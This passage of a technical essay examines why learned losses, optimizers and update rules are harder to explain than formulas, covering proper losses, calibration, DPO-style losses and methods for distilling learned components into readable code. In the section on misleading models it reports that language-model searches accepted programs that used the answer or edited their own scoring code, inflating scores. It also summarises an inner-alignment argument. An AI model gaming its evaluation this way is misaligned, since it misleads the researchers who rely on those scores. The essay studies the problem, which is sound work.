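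They read the networks as dynamical systems, much as others had read small learned optimizers through their fixed points. When there are two options, a single number describes the current preference:

L = ln(P(A₁)/P(A₂))

L is zero when the model is equally likely to choose either option and 1.10 when it has a 75 percent chance of choosing A₁. In a one-unit network, L is the entire state, so a plot of the change in L against L, with one curve for each combination of choice and reward, fully describes the model's behavior.

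Different theories give different plots when an animal prefers A₁, chooses it and gets no reward. In the standard reinforcement-learning model, repeated unrewarded choices move L to zero, which is indifference. A Bayesian model, which infers which option is currently the good one, treats a missing reward for A₁ like a reward for A₂, so L passes through zero and settles on a preference for A₂. The network fitted to one monkey moved towards indifference, like the reinforcement-learning model. But its curves were bent where the standard model has straight lines, which means the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

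With two units, the plot becomes a plane with arrows, and it showed a pattern missing from the classical models. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. When the researchers added this one rule to the hand-written model, it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network. This is good evidence for the explanation, because a rule people can write down recovers most of the lost accuracy. For networks with more than two units, the researchers had to approximate the changes with linear equations, which summarize the changes but don't describe them completely.

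Ji-An and colleagues also applied the method to an artificial agent that had acquired its way of learning through an outer loop. The agent's plot looked more like Bayesian inference than like planning with a model of the task, which earlier researchers had inferred from its behaviour. There were small deviations from Bayesian inference that depended on the order of past events.

### Programs that match the networks

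Language models can now write cognitive models as code, just as they write candidate training algorithms. In *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposed and revised programs that predicted the choices of rats. The programs were more accurate than the best hand-written model, but a simple network was clearly more accurate than both. In a later version of the work, *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), the programs outperformed hand-written models for three species.

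*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) closed most of the remaining gap. Its system, DataDIVER, first searches for the program that predicts best, regardless of length. This search has two levels, unlike the fitting of the networks, because it fits each program's parameters to individual subjects before scoring the program. On five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies, its programs matched recurrent networks on average. They did better on three datasets and worse on the human one, where the average probability they gave to the subject's actual choice was 0.9 percentage points lower.

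These programs had meaningful variable names and plenty of comments, but they were repetitive and nearly three times as long as the hand-written models. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a further search for the simplest program that kept a set share of the improvement over the hand-written model. They measured simplicity with *Halstead effort*, which uses the number of operations and variables to estimate how much work it takes to understand a program.

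| Share of the improvement to keep | Effort, relative to the best-predicting program | How readable the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| No simplification | 100% | Too long and complex to interpret readily |
| 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 10% | Readily understandable |

The programs in the last row took on average 59 percent as much effort as the hand-written models. Across all levels of simplification, 54 of 58 programs still predicted significantly better than those models. Researchers could therefore have a model that was both simpler and more accurate than the one they had been using. Greater accuracy required more complexity only in the second half of the improvement, and the last tenth required the most.

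The size of the network needed seems to depend on how complicated the behaviour is. Two numbers were enough to capture a monkey's choices between two options, but modelling people's choices among three or four took a larger network. All of these tasks are small by machine learning standards, with a handful of options and a reward after almost every choice. A learned optimizer for a large model has far more to respond to, so a network small enough to read may capture much less of what it does.

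### How a readable model can mislead

On the human dataset, Kasenberg and colleagues first misread the discovered programs, whose code had comments and familiar names. They thought the programs used the standard update, in which a value moves part of the way towards each new reward. When they automatically removed pieces of the code, they found that the latest reward could overwrite the chosen option's old value. Only the values of unchosen options changed gradually, drifting towards the recent average reward. The latest reward for an option should therefore encourage people to choose it again, but earlier rewards should, oddly, encourage them to switch. This is because those earlier rewards now raise only the values of the alternatives. The researchers found this pattern in the recorded choices.

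Good predictions can also come from a program that breaks the rules of the task. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a search that tests each program before scoring it. One test changes the data from later trials and checks that the current prediction stays the same. Others check that the program doesn't use the choice it should predict and that it gives the same output every time.

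Kwon and colleagues scored programs on fit and number of parameters combined, with lower scores being better. In one planning task, the full system averaged 221. Without these tests and a step that removes redundant parameters, the average improved to 158, but scores varied enormously between runs. Of the programs that this looser search accepted, 17.8 percent gave inconsistent outputs and 2.5 percent used the answer. They suspect that such violations made the scores look better than they were. They also ran an older system, GeCCo, in which the language model can edit the code that computes the score. In each of three tasks, only three of GeCCo's five final programs were valid.

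A program that reproduces a person's behaviour perfectly may not be the rule that person followed. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles in which people infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. They had a language model edit a few lines of the correct program, and kept an edited version only if it produced the person's exact wrong answer. They found such a program for about half of the wrong answers they considered. For a typical one, at least two different programs fitted equally well.

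## Why is a learned component harder to explain than a formula?

Learned components are hard to explain for several reasons. Hand-written formulas share a few of these problems, and designers can avoid another by restricting what a system may learn. But a formula lets people state what training rewards and change it on purpose, and that advantage is harder to replace.

### The shortest description is a list of weights

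The formula for squared error takes half a line, but the shortest exact description of the forecaster's loss network is a list of its 1,801 weights. The order of that list is partly arbitrary, because the 40 units in each hidden layer can be rearranged in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways without changing the network's output.

The outer loop's code could serve as a shorter description of a learned loss than its weights, but reproducing those weights exactly also requires the same tasks and random seeds. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses a similar proposal for ordinary networks, which is to describe the architecture, objective and learning algorithm instead of the individual computations. It notes that the training data are still far from compact. For a learned loss, such a description also explains only where the function came from. A reader with only this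 description would have to repeat all of meta-training to find the loss for a single forecast.

A network with many weights can still compute a simple function. One with 1,801 weights could compute something very close to squared error, and a plot would reveal it. Lillicrap and Kording imagine an intermediate language in which people could write powerful networks as high-level code, without training them. Raymond's group came close to this with EvoMAL's confidence-limiting loss, since they understood it well enough to write their own loss with much the same effect. Until someone finds a shorter description of this kind, researchers have to go back to the network to answer any question about the component.

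### A formula allows proofs

Suppose that rain has a true probability p and a program reports q. If y is 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, the expected value of a loss ℓ(q, y) is

L_p(q) = p·ℓ(q, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(q, 0)

A loss is proper if q = p gives the lowest expected loss for every p, and *strictly* proper if every other q gives a higher expected loss. *Fast Rates for Swap-Agnostic Learning of Proper Losses* (2026) uses this standard definition. The idea is older than deep learning and appears in a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy about scoring people's probability judgements, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026).

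The table compares three losses for p = 0.7. Log loss is cross-entropy for two outcomes. The last row adds 10 percent label smoothing, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05.

| Loss | Expected loss at q = 0.68 | At q = 0.70 | At q = 1 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.6118 | 0.6109 | Infinite | 0.70 |
| Absolute error | 0.428 | 0.420 | 0.300 | 1 |
| Log loss with label smoothing | 0.6269 | 0.6278 | Infinite | 0.68 |

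The slope of the expected log loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. The expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, so it keeps falling until q reaches 1. With label smoothing, the average target is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, so the best value of q is 0.68.

Two of these three formulas are not proper, so a readable loss can still distort probabilities. But the formula makes the distortion easy to find and sometimes to undo. Label smoothing turns every true probability p into 0.9p + 0.05, so subtracting 0.05 from the reported probability and dividing by 0.9 recovers p. With absolute error, the true probability can't be recovered, because every probability above one half becomes 1.

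With an unconstrained loss network, nobody knows in advance how the loss distorts probabilities, so an output of 0.68 may not mean a 68 percent chance. If the loss is fixed and has only two inputs, an analyst can find out by computing the output that minimizes expected loss for each of many true probabilities. This is harder when the loss has twenty inputs or changes at every step.

A forecasting model is *calibrated* if events happen as often as it predicts, so that rain falls on 70 percent of the days for which it forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain. A proper loss favours calibration, but the simple proof covers only a model that reaches the lowest possible expected loss, and real models rarely do. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a weaker condition is enough. A model is close to calibrated if and only if no gentle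 adjustment of its finished forecasts would lower the proper loss by much.

For example, suppose a program forecasts a 90 percent chance of an event on days when the true chance is 70 percent. Changing those forecasts to 70 percent lowers the expected log loss from 0.76 to 0.61, so a model that can make this correction has not yet minimized its log loss. The same correction raises the expected absolute error from 0.34 to 0.42.

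Even with a proper loss, calibration can fail in practice. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern deep classifiers are systematically overconfident. Their repair, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. A low loss doesn't prove calibration either, because a complex model can achieve a low loss through high accuracy, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out. Engineers therefore have to measure calibration whatever loss they use. They can also measure and repair the calibration of a model trained on a learned loss, which partly makes up for the missing proof.

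### Learning a loss that stays proper

A loss is proper if the forecasts that minimize it match the true probabilities. Designers can keep the proof of this property by restricting which losses a system can learn. Nock and Menon (2020) complain in *Supervised Learning* that recent work on learned losses had ignored properness and so risked producing losses without it.

Their approach builds on an older result that links proper losses to convex curves, which bend upwards throughout. Each such curve F, drawn over the probabilities from 0 to 1, defines a loss. When the program reports q, the loss depends on the straight line that touches the curve at q. It is minus the line's height at 1 if it rains, and minus its height at 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss is then minus the line's height at the true probability p. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so the line's height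 at p is greatest, and the expected loss smallest, when q = p.

With F(q) = q² − q, this recipe gives squared error. A network can supply F instead, and the loss will be proper for any weights that keep F convex. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so learning F amounts to learning an increasing function. *DPO Unchained* (2025) uses the same theory to derive losses for training language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

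Nock and Menon's algorithm, BregmanTron, alternates between adjusting a classifier and refitting an increasing function that converts the classifier's scores into probabilities. It fits both to the same training data, with no outer loop. The classifier ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99.7 percent of the time on handwritten digits and 97.9 percent on clothing images, compared with 99.9 and 98.5 percent for logistic regression, which uses log loss. The learned functions were slightly lopsided, so a score of zero did not mean a probability of 50 percent, even on artificial data for which the correct function was symmetric. Properness guarantees what the best forecast is, but it doesn't explain features of the loss such as this lopsidedness.

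Later versions did better. *All your loss are belong to Bayes* (Walder and Nock, 2020) infers a distribution of possible losses. It builds each increasing function by accumulating the squares of a random function, which are never negative, so every loss drawn is valid. *LegendreTron* (Lam, Walder and colleagues, 2023) extends learned proper losses to many categories with networks whose architecture makes them convex. Both methods reached 99.2 percent on the clothing test, ahead of logistic regression. With a deeper image classifier, however, LegendreTron raised accuracy on clothing only from 92.80 to 92.88 percent.

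Keeping the loss proper can require more computation. On a dataset with 1,000 categories, LegendreTron took 4 hours of computing time and logistic regression took 0.75 hours, partly because LegendreTron made more passes through the data. The restriction also excludes losses that help because they are not proper, such as label smoothing.

Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, shows how much this can matter when training data contain errors. Sarkar replaced 40 percent of the training labels in a digit-recognition task with wrong ones and tested the resulting networks on correct labels. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

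| Loss | Proper? | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | No | 92.6% | 2.8 points |
| Sarkar's quadratic loss | Yes | 92.1% | 35.0 points |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 91.5% | 39.1 points |

These are averages of only five runs, and the differences in accuracy are small, but the gap in calibration is large. This is probably because a proper loss favours forecasts that match the probabilities of the training labels, including the wrong labels. After the corruption, even an unmistakable 7 has only a 60 percent probability of being labelled 7. A proper loss guarantees the right probabilities for the training data, which may not be the probabilities people want.

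One compromise is to add a term of limited size to a proper loss. Sarkar proves that one such hand-written term can shift the best forecast only by a limited amount, and the argument also works for a term that a network computes. Under squared error, reporting q when the true probability is p raises the expected loss by exactly (q − p)². If a network adds between 0 and 0.01 to the loss, the best report must lie within 0.1 of p, because a larger deviation would increase the expected squared error by more than the network's term could decrease. For p = 0.7, we therefore know without interpreting the network that the best report is between 0.6 and 0.8.

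### Numbers without an assigned meaning

*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) assigns a loss two roles, measuring how far predictions are from their targets and guiding optimization. The outer loop evaluates a learned loss only by how well it guides optimization, so the loss's values don't have to measure how far off the predictions are.

Researchers can check a value function against the rewards an agent later collects, but DiscoRL's discovered predictions have no definition to check them against. The rule would also have scored the same in the outer loop if the 600 entries of a prediction had been in a different order, with the weights rearranged to match. Researchers therefore can't infer from good performance what any one entry represents.

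### Different components can produce the same training

By convention, the loss defines the goal, the optimizer controls the speed of training, and a *regularizer*, such as a penalty on large parameters, favours simpler models. But training depends only on how these parts together change the parameters. Under plain gradient descent, for example, doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Other parts can substitute for one another in less obvious ways.

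We can again use the one-parameter model ŷ = wx, with x = 1, a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The slope of squared error is 2(w − 2). A second system uses the loss ½(w − 4)², which is lowest at w = 4, and a regularizer ½w², which pulls w towards 0. Their slopes, w − 4 and w, add up to 2(w − 2), so both systems take w from 0 to 0.4, 0.72 and 0.976, and eventually converge to 2. Someone who read only the second system's loss would conclude that it was training the model to output 4.

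Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* if several values fit the available evidence equally well. The outer loop evaluates components only by the performance of the models they train, so it can't distinguish between components that produce the same training. Which one it finds depends on the starting weights and the search method. Nock and Menon raise the related question of whether very different combinations of loss and classifier can be almost equally good, but don't answer it.

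LegendreTron can be described equally well as learning a loss or as adding layers to a model with a fixed loss. During training, it maximizes the ordinary log-likelihood, which is the same as minimizing cross-entropy, and a learned network converts the classifier's scores into probabilities. Lam and colleagues describe this as learning a loss, though they attribute some of the improvement to the extra capacity of the added layers.

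Experiments can separate some of these roles. Raymond compared AdaLFL, which adapts the whole loss during training, with a method that kept the standard loss and adapted only the learning rate. AdaLFL had the lower average error on nine of twelve tasks, which suggests that it does more than tune the learning rate. But adapting only the learning rate gave a lower error on the other three, including CIFAR-100 (22.9 percent against AdaLFL's 26.7). Raymond suspects that the preset learning rates were poor for those tasks.

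Hand-written systems have this problem too, since their parts can also substitute for one another. But people usually put the goal in the loss and leave the speed of learning to the optimizer, so readers can rely on that convention. An outer loop may not divide the work this way, because nothing requires it to.

### One output among thousands of updates

The output of a learned loss or optimizer is harder to check than a classifier's label, which a person can compare with the picture immediately, because it matters only through the model that results from thousands of updates. Suppose the training data leave one parameter undetermined, as is common in large networks, and a learned loss has a slope of 0.001 with respect to that parameter. The slope would be too small to notice on a plot, but at a learning rate of 0.1 it moves the parameter by 1 over 10,000 steps, which may change how the model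 responds to unfamiliar inputs. A short test run would miss this drift, just as a short meta-training horizon can favour the wrong step size.

A formula also acts through thousands of updates, but we can often predict where training should end without following each one. For example, the best single forecast under squared error is the mean, so training should end there. We can do the same for a fixed learned loss if we can find its minimum. An update rule that sets targets directly, like DiscoRL's, may not minimize any function. In that case, the only general way to find out where training leads is to run it.

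### When nobody can state what training rewarded

People often explain a trained model's behaviour by saying that its training objective rewarded that behaviour. For example, a forecaster trained on absolute error largely ignores a faulty thermometer's reading of 34 degrees, because the median gives the lowest absolute error and one extreme reading barely changes the median. This explanation requires a statement of the objective, an argument about which behaviour scores best, and some reason to think that training got close to that behaviour, but it doesn't require inspecting the model's weights.

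Nobody can state what a black-box loss rewards. We still know the meta-objective, but it is one step further removed from the model's behaviour. It can explain that the outer loop kept a particular loss because models trained with it scored well. To explain a particular behaviour, we would also need to know that the behaviour improved the score and wasn't a side effect, and that the loss has the same effect on the new task as it did in meta-training.

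EvoMAL's search selected losses by error rate, and no one would have predicted the confidence limit from that meta-objective, but it is easy to see in the loss's formula. If the loss had been a network, an engineer might have noticed that models trained with it were unusually cautious, but would have needed experiments to find out whether the data, the architecture or the loss was the cause.

### How much of this is special to learned components?

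A readable loss function narrows down the possible causes when something goes wrong, even though the network trained with it is still opaque. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the forecast is the true probability, so if a classifier is overconfident on new data from the same source, the cause must be the limited training data, the architecture or the training process. With a learned loss that no one has explained, the loss itself could also be the cause.

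*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, argues that a loss doesn't have to express a goal. Turner compares a loss to a chisel. The loss shapes the network through a series of changes, and it doesn't have to resemble the intended result any more than a chisel has to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, although that isn't the final aim. A model trained on a loss also doesn't necessarily end up pursuing a low loss, a problem known as inner alignment. On this view, "because training rewarded it" isn't quite right as an explanation of a model's behavior, even when the loss is a formula.

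The essay cites another researcher, Rohin Shah, who likens explanation by objective to Newtonian mechanics and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, since the first is easier to use and the second more accurate. An approximation can still be useful, and absolute error does lead a forecaster towards the median. The chisel view also makes it more important to know what a loss does, because Turner thinks the central problem is to predict how training signals shape a network's internal workings. The dog's trainer knows what earns a treat, but people using a black-box loss can find out what it rewards only by running it on particular cases.

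Even a short formula like Adam's doesn't let researchers predict all its effects. They still disagree about whether Adam produces models that do worse on new data than models trained with plain gradient descent. But they know what Adam does at each step, and can change one decay rate knowing exactly which average it affects. With a learned optimizer, they would first have to find out what the rule does.

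The clearest advantage a formula keeps despite these objections is that people can change it deliberately. Suppose a hospital wants its diagnostic model to give twice as much weight to patients who have a disease. With log loss, an engineer doubles the loss for those patients. The prediction that minimizes expected loss for a patient with a true risk p becomes 2p/(1 + p), so a 10 percent risk appears as 18 percent, and the engineer can calculate this before training anything. If the loss is a network, someone has to compute the effect of doubling it for that network. A learned update rule may have no such term to double. The designers would then have to put the new priority into the meta-objective, repeat the meta-training and test whether the resulting models reflect it.

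## Can a learned component be turned back into something readable?

Researchers have tried three ways to get a readable component: plotting a trained network and writing a formula by hand, searching for formulas directly, and having a computer fit a formula to a network's outputs. A newer, fourth way is to have a language model write the component as code. All four work best for components with few inputs, and none guarantees that people will understand the result.

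### Reading a formula off a plot

The clearest success is *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022). Lu, Kuba and colleagues trained a network to replace one part of PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and then replaced the network with a two-line formula.

PPO collects a batch of play and takes several gradient steps on it. For each action in the batch, let r be the action's probability under the changing policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. The agent adjusts its policy to raise the average of

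rA − f(r, A)

The term rA pushes the policy to make good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. The penalty f limits how much the policy changes, because a batch collected by one policy is poor evidence about a very different one. PPO's penalty typically cancels any further push once r rises above 1.2 for a good action or falls below 0.8 for a bad one.

Learned Policy Optimisation puts a network in place of f. A theory called mirror learning guarantees that the policy keeps improving until it is optimal, provided that the penalty meets three conditions:

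- It is never negative.
- It is zero at r = 1, where the policy has not changed.
- Its slope is zero at r = 1.

The guarantee assumes that the agent fully maximizes the objective at each update, which real agents only approximate. The network meets the conditions whatever its weights are. Its inputs, such as 1 − r and A·log r, are all zero at r = 1, and it has no constant terms, so its output there is also zero. Subtracting 0.000001 from the output before setting negative values to zero also keeps the penalty flat around r = 1.

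The outer loop therefore only had to find the shape of the penalty. It used evolution strategies on a single task, the simulated Ant, and started from PPO's penalty. A version that started from random weights did much worse, although it rediscovered PPO's limit for bad actions.

Since the penalty depends only on r and A, a heat map can show all of it. Lu and colleagues plotted the slope of the objective with respect to r, which shows how strongly training pushes an action's probability up or down. They saw two main differences from PPO and wrote a formula that reproduces both, called Discovered Policy Optimisation:

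f(r, A) = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2)) if A ≥ 0

f(r, A) = max(0, A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r / 0.6)) if A < 0

tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. The table compares the push in the two algorithms. A positive push makes the action more likely.

| Advantage A | Ratio r | Push in PPO | Push in Discovered Policy Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
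| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.07 |

For good actions, the push continues past PPO's limit but gradually weakens. At r = 3 it is weaker for an advantage of 3 than for an advantage of 1, which may be sensible because extreme advantages can come from errors in the value function. For bad actions, the push eventually reverses, so the agent keeps trying actions that looked poor. With A = −1, this happens when the probability has fallen to about 56 percent of its old value. Both features spread probability over more actions. The policy's entropy stayed higher than under PPO, even without an added term to encourage it.

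In eight simulated robot tasks, the network and the formula both beat PPO in most cases, and the formula performed as well as the network. Lu and colleagues kept the settings that others had chosen for PPO. The network's plot had small spikes near r = 1, but adding them to the formula did not help, so they were probably side effects of the network's architecture. As with the learned optimizer that turned out to be momentum, the formula is a convincing explanation because it can replace the network. The penalty may still be tailored to the PPO implementation that Lu and colleagues built on.

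This worked partly because the researchers gave the network only two quantities so that they could analyze the result. They had considered giving it more information, such as the progress of training.

### Searching for formulas directly

EvoMAL found its classification losses by searching for formulas, and other groups have done the same for optimizers and reinforcement learning. The best-known result is Lion, which researchers at Google introduced in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). The search treated optimizers as short programs, started from hand-written ones and mutated them. It tested candidates on small tasks, so the researchers added further stages to select programs that also worked on larger tasks and to simplify them. Each step of Lion has three parts:

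1. Mix the running average m with the current gradient g: c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
2. Update each parameter w using only the sign of c: w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw).
3. Update the average with a different decay rate: m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g.

Here η is the learning rate and λw is weight decay. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradients. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) notes that Lion also saves memory, since it keeps one running average while Adam keeps two. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, that saves 4 gigabytes.

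Lion matched or outperformed Adam on language modelling, and its advantage grew with the number of examples per step. In some settings the improvement was small or statistically insignificant. Google uses Lion to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

The formula also makes a weakness easy to find. If a parameter is 0.004 from its best value and the learning rate is 0.01, Lion jumps back and forth across that value for as long as the learning rate stays the same. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the sign function can cause convergence problems and describes a variant that replaces it with the arctangent, a smooth curve. People could make this change without repeating the search.

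*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), by John Co-Reyes and colleagues, searched for losses and started from DQN. DQN's loss is δ², where δ is an action's estimated value Q minus its temporal-difference target. In one experiment, the best losses all had the form

δ² + kQ

The slope of this loss with respect to Q is 2δ + k, which is zero at δ = −k/2, so each estimate settles k/2 below its target. With k = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the last estimate before the end of a game is 0.05 too low. The one before it is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095 too low, and the error approaches 0.5 far from the end. Lowering the estimates can be useful because DQN builds each target from the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to make the targets too high. The paper relates the loss to conservative Q-learning, a hand-written method that also lowers value estimates.

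The search used three small grid worlds. Over ten runs per environment, the loss matched or outperformed DQN and an improved version of DQN on almost all the training and test environments.

### Fitting a formula to a trained network

Direct search takes a lot of computation because testing each candidate means training a model with it. *Symbolic distillation* avoids most of this computation. Researchers first train a network and record its outputs for many inputs, then search for a formula that gives the same outputs. To check a candidate, they only need to compare its outputs with the recorded ones.

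*Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022), by Wenqing Zheng and colleagues, searched for formulas that could reproduce the outputs of a recurrent learned optimizer whose only input was the gradient. A simple formula has no hidden state, so the researchers gave the search a fixed window of recent inputs instead. The search produced equations ranging from simple to complex, and the paper reports that they fitted the network's outputs accurately.

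The equations tended to limit the effect of large gradients, much like the clipping that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in their optimizers. But Zheng and colleagues suggest that the search may favour such functions anyway, because they reduce uncertainty when the gradient data are noisy. A feature of a distilled formula can therefore come from the search rather than the network.

A distilled formula also doesn't automatically keep the network's guarantees. Goldie and colleagues distilled their own versions of Learned Policy Optimisation and restricted the search to formulas that use r only through log r and r − 1, to steer it towards valid penalties. For A = 1, one of the resulting formulas still has a slope of about 0.57 at r = 1, where mirror learning requires a slope of zero. The formula that Lu and colleagues wrote by hand meets all three of mirror learning's conditions.

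### Language models that write the component

A language model can propose a component as code, receive its score and propose another. One early system produced DiscoPOP, a loss for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Let ρ measure how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other, so that ρ starts at zero. The usual hand-written method, direct preference optimization, has the loss log(1 + e^(−βρ)), which falls steadily as ρ rises. According to *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), DiscoPOP blends this with an exponential:

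(1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s · e^(−βρ), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−βρ/τ))

The paper singles out this loss because it did consistently well on tasks outside the search, but its shape is odd. With β and τ both at 0.05, the loss is 0.85 at ρ = 0, rises to 0.88 near ρ = 1.4, and dips to 0.79 near ρ = −2.4. Training starts at ρ = 0, so the loss at first pushes the model towards the answer that people rejected. The paper calls the behaviour at ρ = 0 surprising. A reader can calculate this behaviour from the formula, but it isn't obvious why a loss with this shape works well.

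DiscoPOP's search scored each loss on the final task. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead searches a family of losses with adjustable parameters on simulated robots, then transfers the result to language models. This restricts the possible losses, but each test takes less compute.

Later systems rewrite much more than a loss. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* banned bootstrapping, temporal-difference errors and the usual pairing of a policy with a value function, to see whether an unfamiliar algorithm would emerge. The two best algorithms came from GPT-5.2. Both learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. One then trains the policy to imitate the plans.

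In a simulated swimming task, the two algorithms scored 248 and 220, while PPO scored 95. In a walking task, they scored 1,604 and 1,298, far below the 4,595 scored by soft actor-critic (SAC), another hand-written algorithm. These scores come from the peak of each training run, and performance often declined afterwards. The researchers describe the algorithms as new combinations of known mechanisms, which is much easier to judge from code than from a network's weights.

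Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDISCOVER*, kept the standard mechanisms and had a language model edit up to five parts of a working algorithm, including the value targets, the losses and the exploration bonus. The edited programs beat the originals on all 26 combinations of algorithm and task, with a median gain of 40 percent for SAC. Much of this improvement came from weak starting code, because when the search started from strong open-source versions of SAC, the median gain was 2.6 percent, and six of the nine gains were smaller than the variation between training runs.

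In 16 of 17 tasks, the best SAC program replaced squared error in the value loss with a function that grows more slowly for large errors. People already knew this technique, but its repeated discovery is evidence that it helps.

### Which method suits which component?

In 2025, Goldie and colleagues compared five ways of producing a component for reinforcement learning. Black-box learning trains a network in an outer loop. Two others distill that network into a second one, either the same size or with layers half as wide. The last two are symbolic distillation and having a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, propose components.

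They tested Learned Policy Optimisation, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) and two learned optimizers. The simpler optimizer receives only the parameter, its gradient and six running averages. The other, OPEN (Optimisation for Plasticity, Exploration and Non-stationarity), was designed for problems specific to reinforcement learning. For example, units in an agent's network can stop responding, so OPEN also receives a measure of each unit's activity. Its other inputs include the layer's depth and the progress of training. It receives the size and sign of each gradient quantity separately, along with a random number to encourage exploration, for a total of 20 inputs.

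LPG was meta-trained on grid worlds, and the other components were meta-trained on either Ant or four simplified Atari games. The other components were also tested on three simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game. The table shows how the two readable methods performed.

| Component | Symbolic distillation | Language-model proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Policy Optimisation | About as good as the network | Worst on familiar tasks, best on new ones |
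| Simple optimizer, 8 inputs | Poor | Best by far |
| OPEN without memory, 20 inputs | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Not attempted | Better than the network on new tasks |
| LPG, with memory | Not attempted | Not attempted |

The language model needed a good algorithm to start from, and nobody had one that fitted LPG's unusual prediction vector. It started from Adam for OPEN with memory, and its best proposal was very close to Adam. It could not combine all of OPEN's inputs into a good optimizer, and many of its programs produced errors. The researchers also tuned the learning rate of its optimizers for each environment, which gave those optimizers an advantage over the networks.

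Goldie and colleagues judged the methods on six measures: performance on familiar tasks, performance on new tasks, the amount of experience needed, meta-training time, running time and interpretability. Their summary leaves out the two performance measures and adds scalability, meaning how well a method handles many inputs and long training.

| Method | Interpretability | Scalability | Experience needed | Meta-training time | Running time |
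|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model proposal | Good | Medium | Little | Short | Short |
| Symbolic distillation | Medium | Poor | None beyond the network's | Medium to long | Short |
| Distillation into a smaller network | Poor | Good | None beyond the network's | Medium | Medium |
| Distillation into a network of the same size | Poor | Good | None beyond the network's | Long | Long |
| Black-box learning | Poor | Best | Much | Long | Long |

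The most scalable method was also one of the least readable. Copying a network into another of the same size sometimes improved results on new tasks, but the copy was no easier to read. The Lion paper suggested that symbolic components should generalize better than networks, but Goldie and colleagues found little support for this when the formulas came from distillation.

Components with memory are especially hard to distil. Zheng and colleagues' optimizer had one input and a window of 20 steps, so their formulas could draw on 20 variables. LPG has 19 inputs, so the same window would give 19 × 20 = 380 variables, and OPEN would need 400. A formula that used each of the 380 variables once would need at least 379 operations to combine them, for a total of at least 759 elements. Goldie and colleagues limited their distilled optimizers to 60 elements, and the number of possible formulas grows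 exponentially with length.

Even without memory, 20 inputs were too many. One formula distilled from OPEN uses only a single running average and the random number, and it comes to roughly

−0.00041 − 0.00014 × (random number)

The average hardly affects the result, so the formula moves every parameter by nearly the same amount, regardless of its gradient. The formula is easy to read, and a reader can see immediately that it isn't a useful optimizer.

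Goldie and colleagues ran meta-training only once per component because it takes a lot of compute, so chance may explain some of the differences. They rated interpretability by their own judgement and did not test whether readers could predict what a component would do. Much stronger models have also replaced o3-mini. GPT-5.2 has since written complete training procedures that work, so current models may do better with 20 inputs.

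### Is readable code also understood?

Goldie and colleagues rated the language model's programs as the most interpretable partly because the model wrote explanations of them. Those explanations can leave out important behaviour. In one of the model's replacements for PPO's penalty, the last line multiplies a positive number by the advantage and replaces negative results with zero. The penalty is therefore always zero for bad actions, whose advantage is negative, so nothing limits how far an update can reduce their probability. The comment on that line describes only how it keeps the penalty from being negative.

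Comments can also be wrong. A program for OPEN labels one running average "fast" and another "slow", but under the definition in the model's instructions, the labels should be swapped. The sample code in the same instructions uses the opposite convention from that definition, so a reader can't tell from the program alone which is right.

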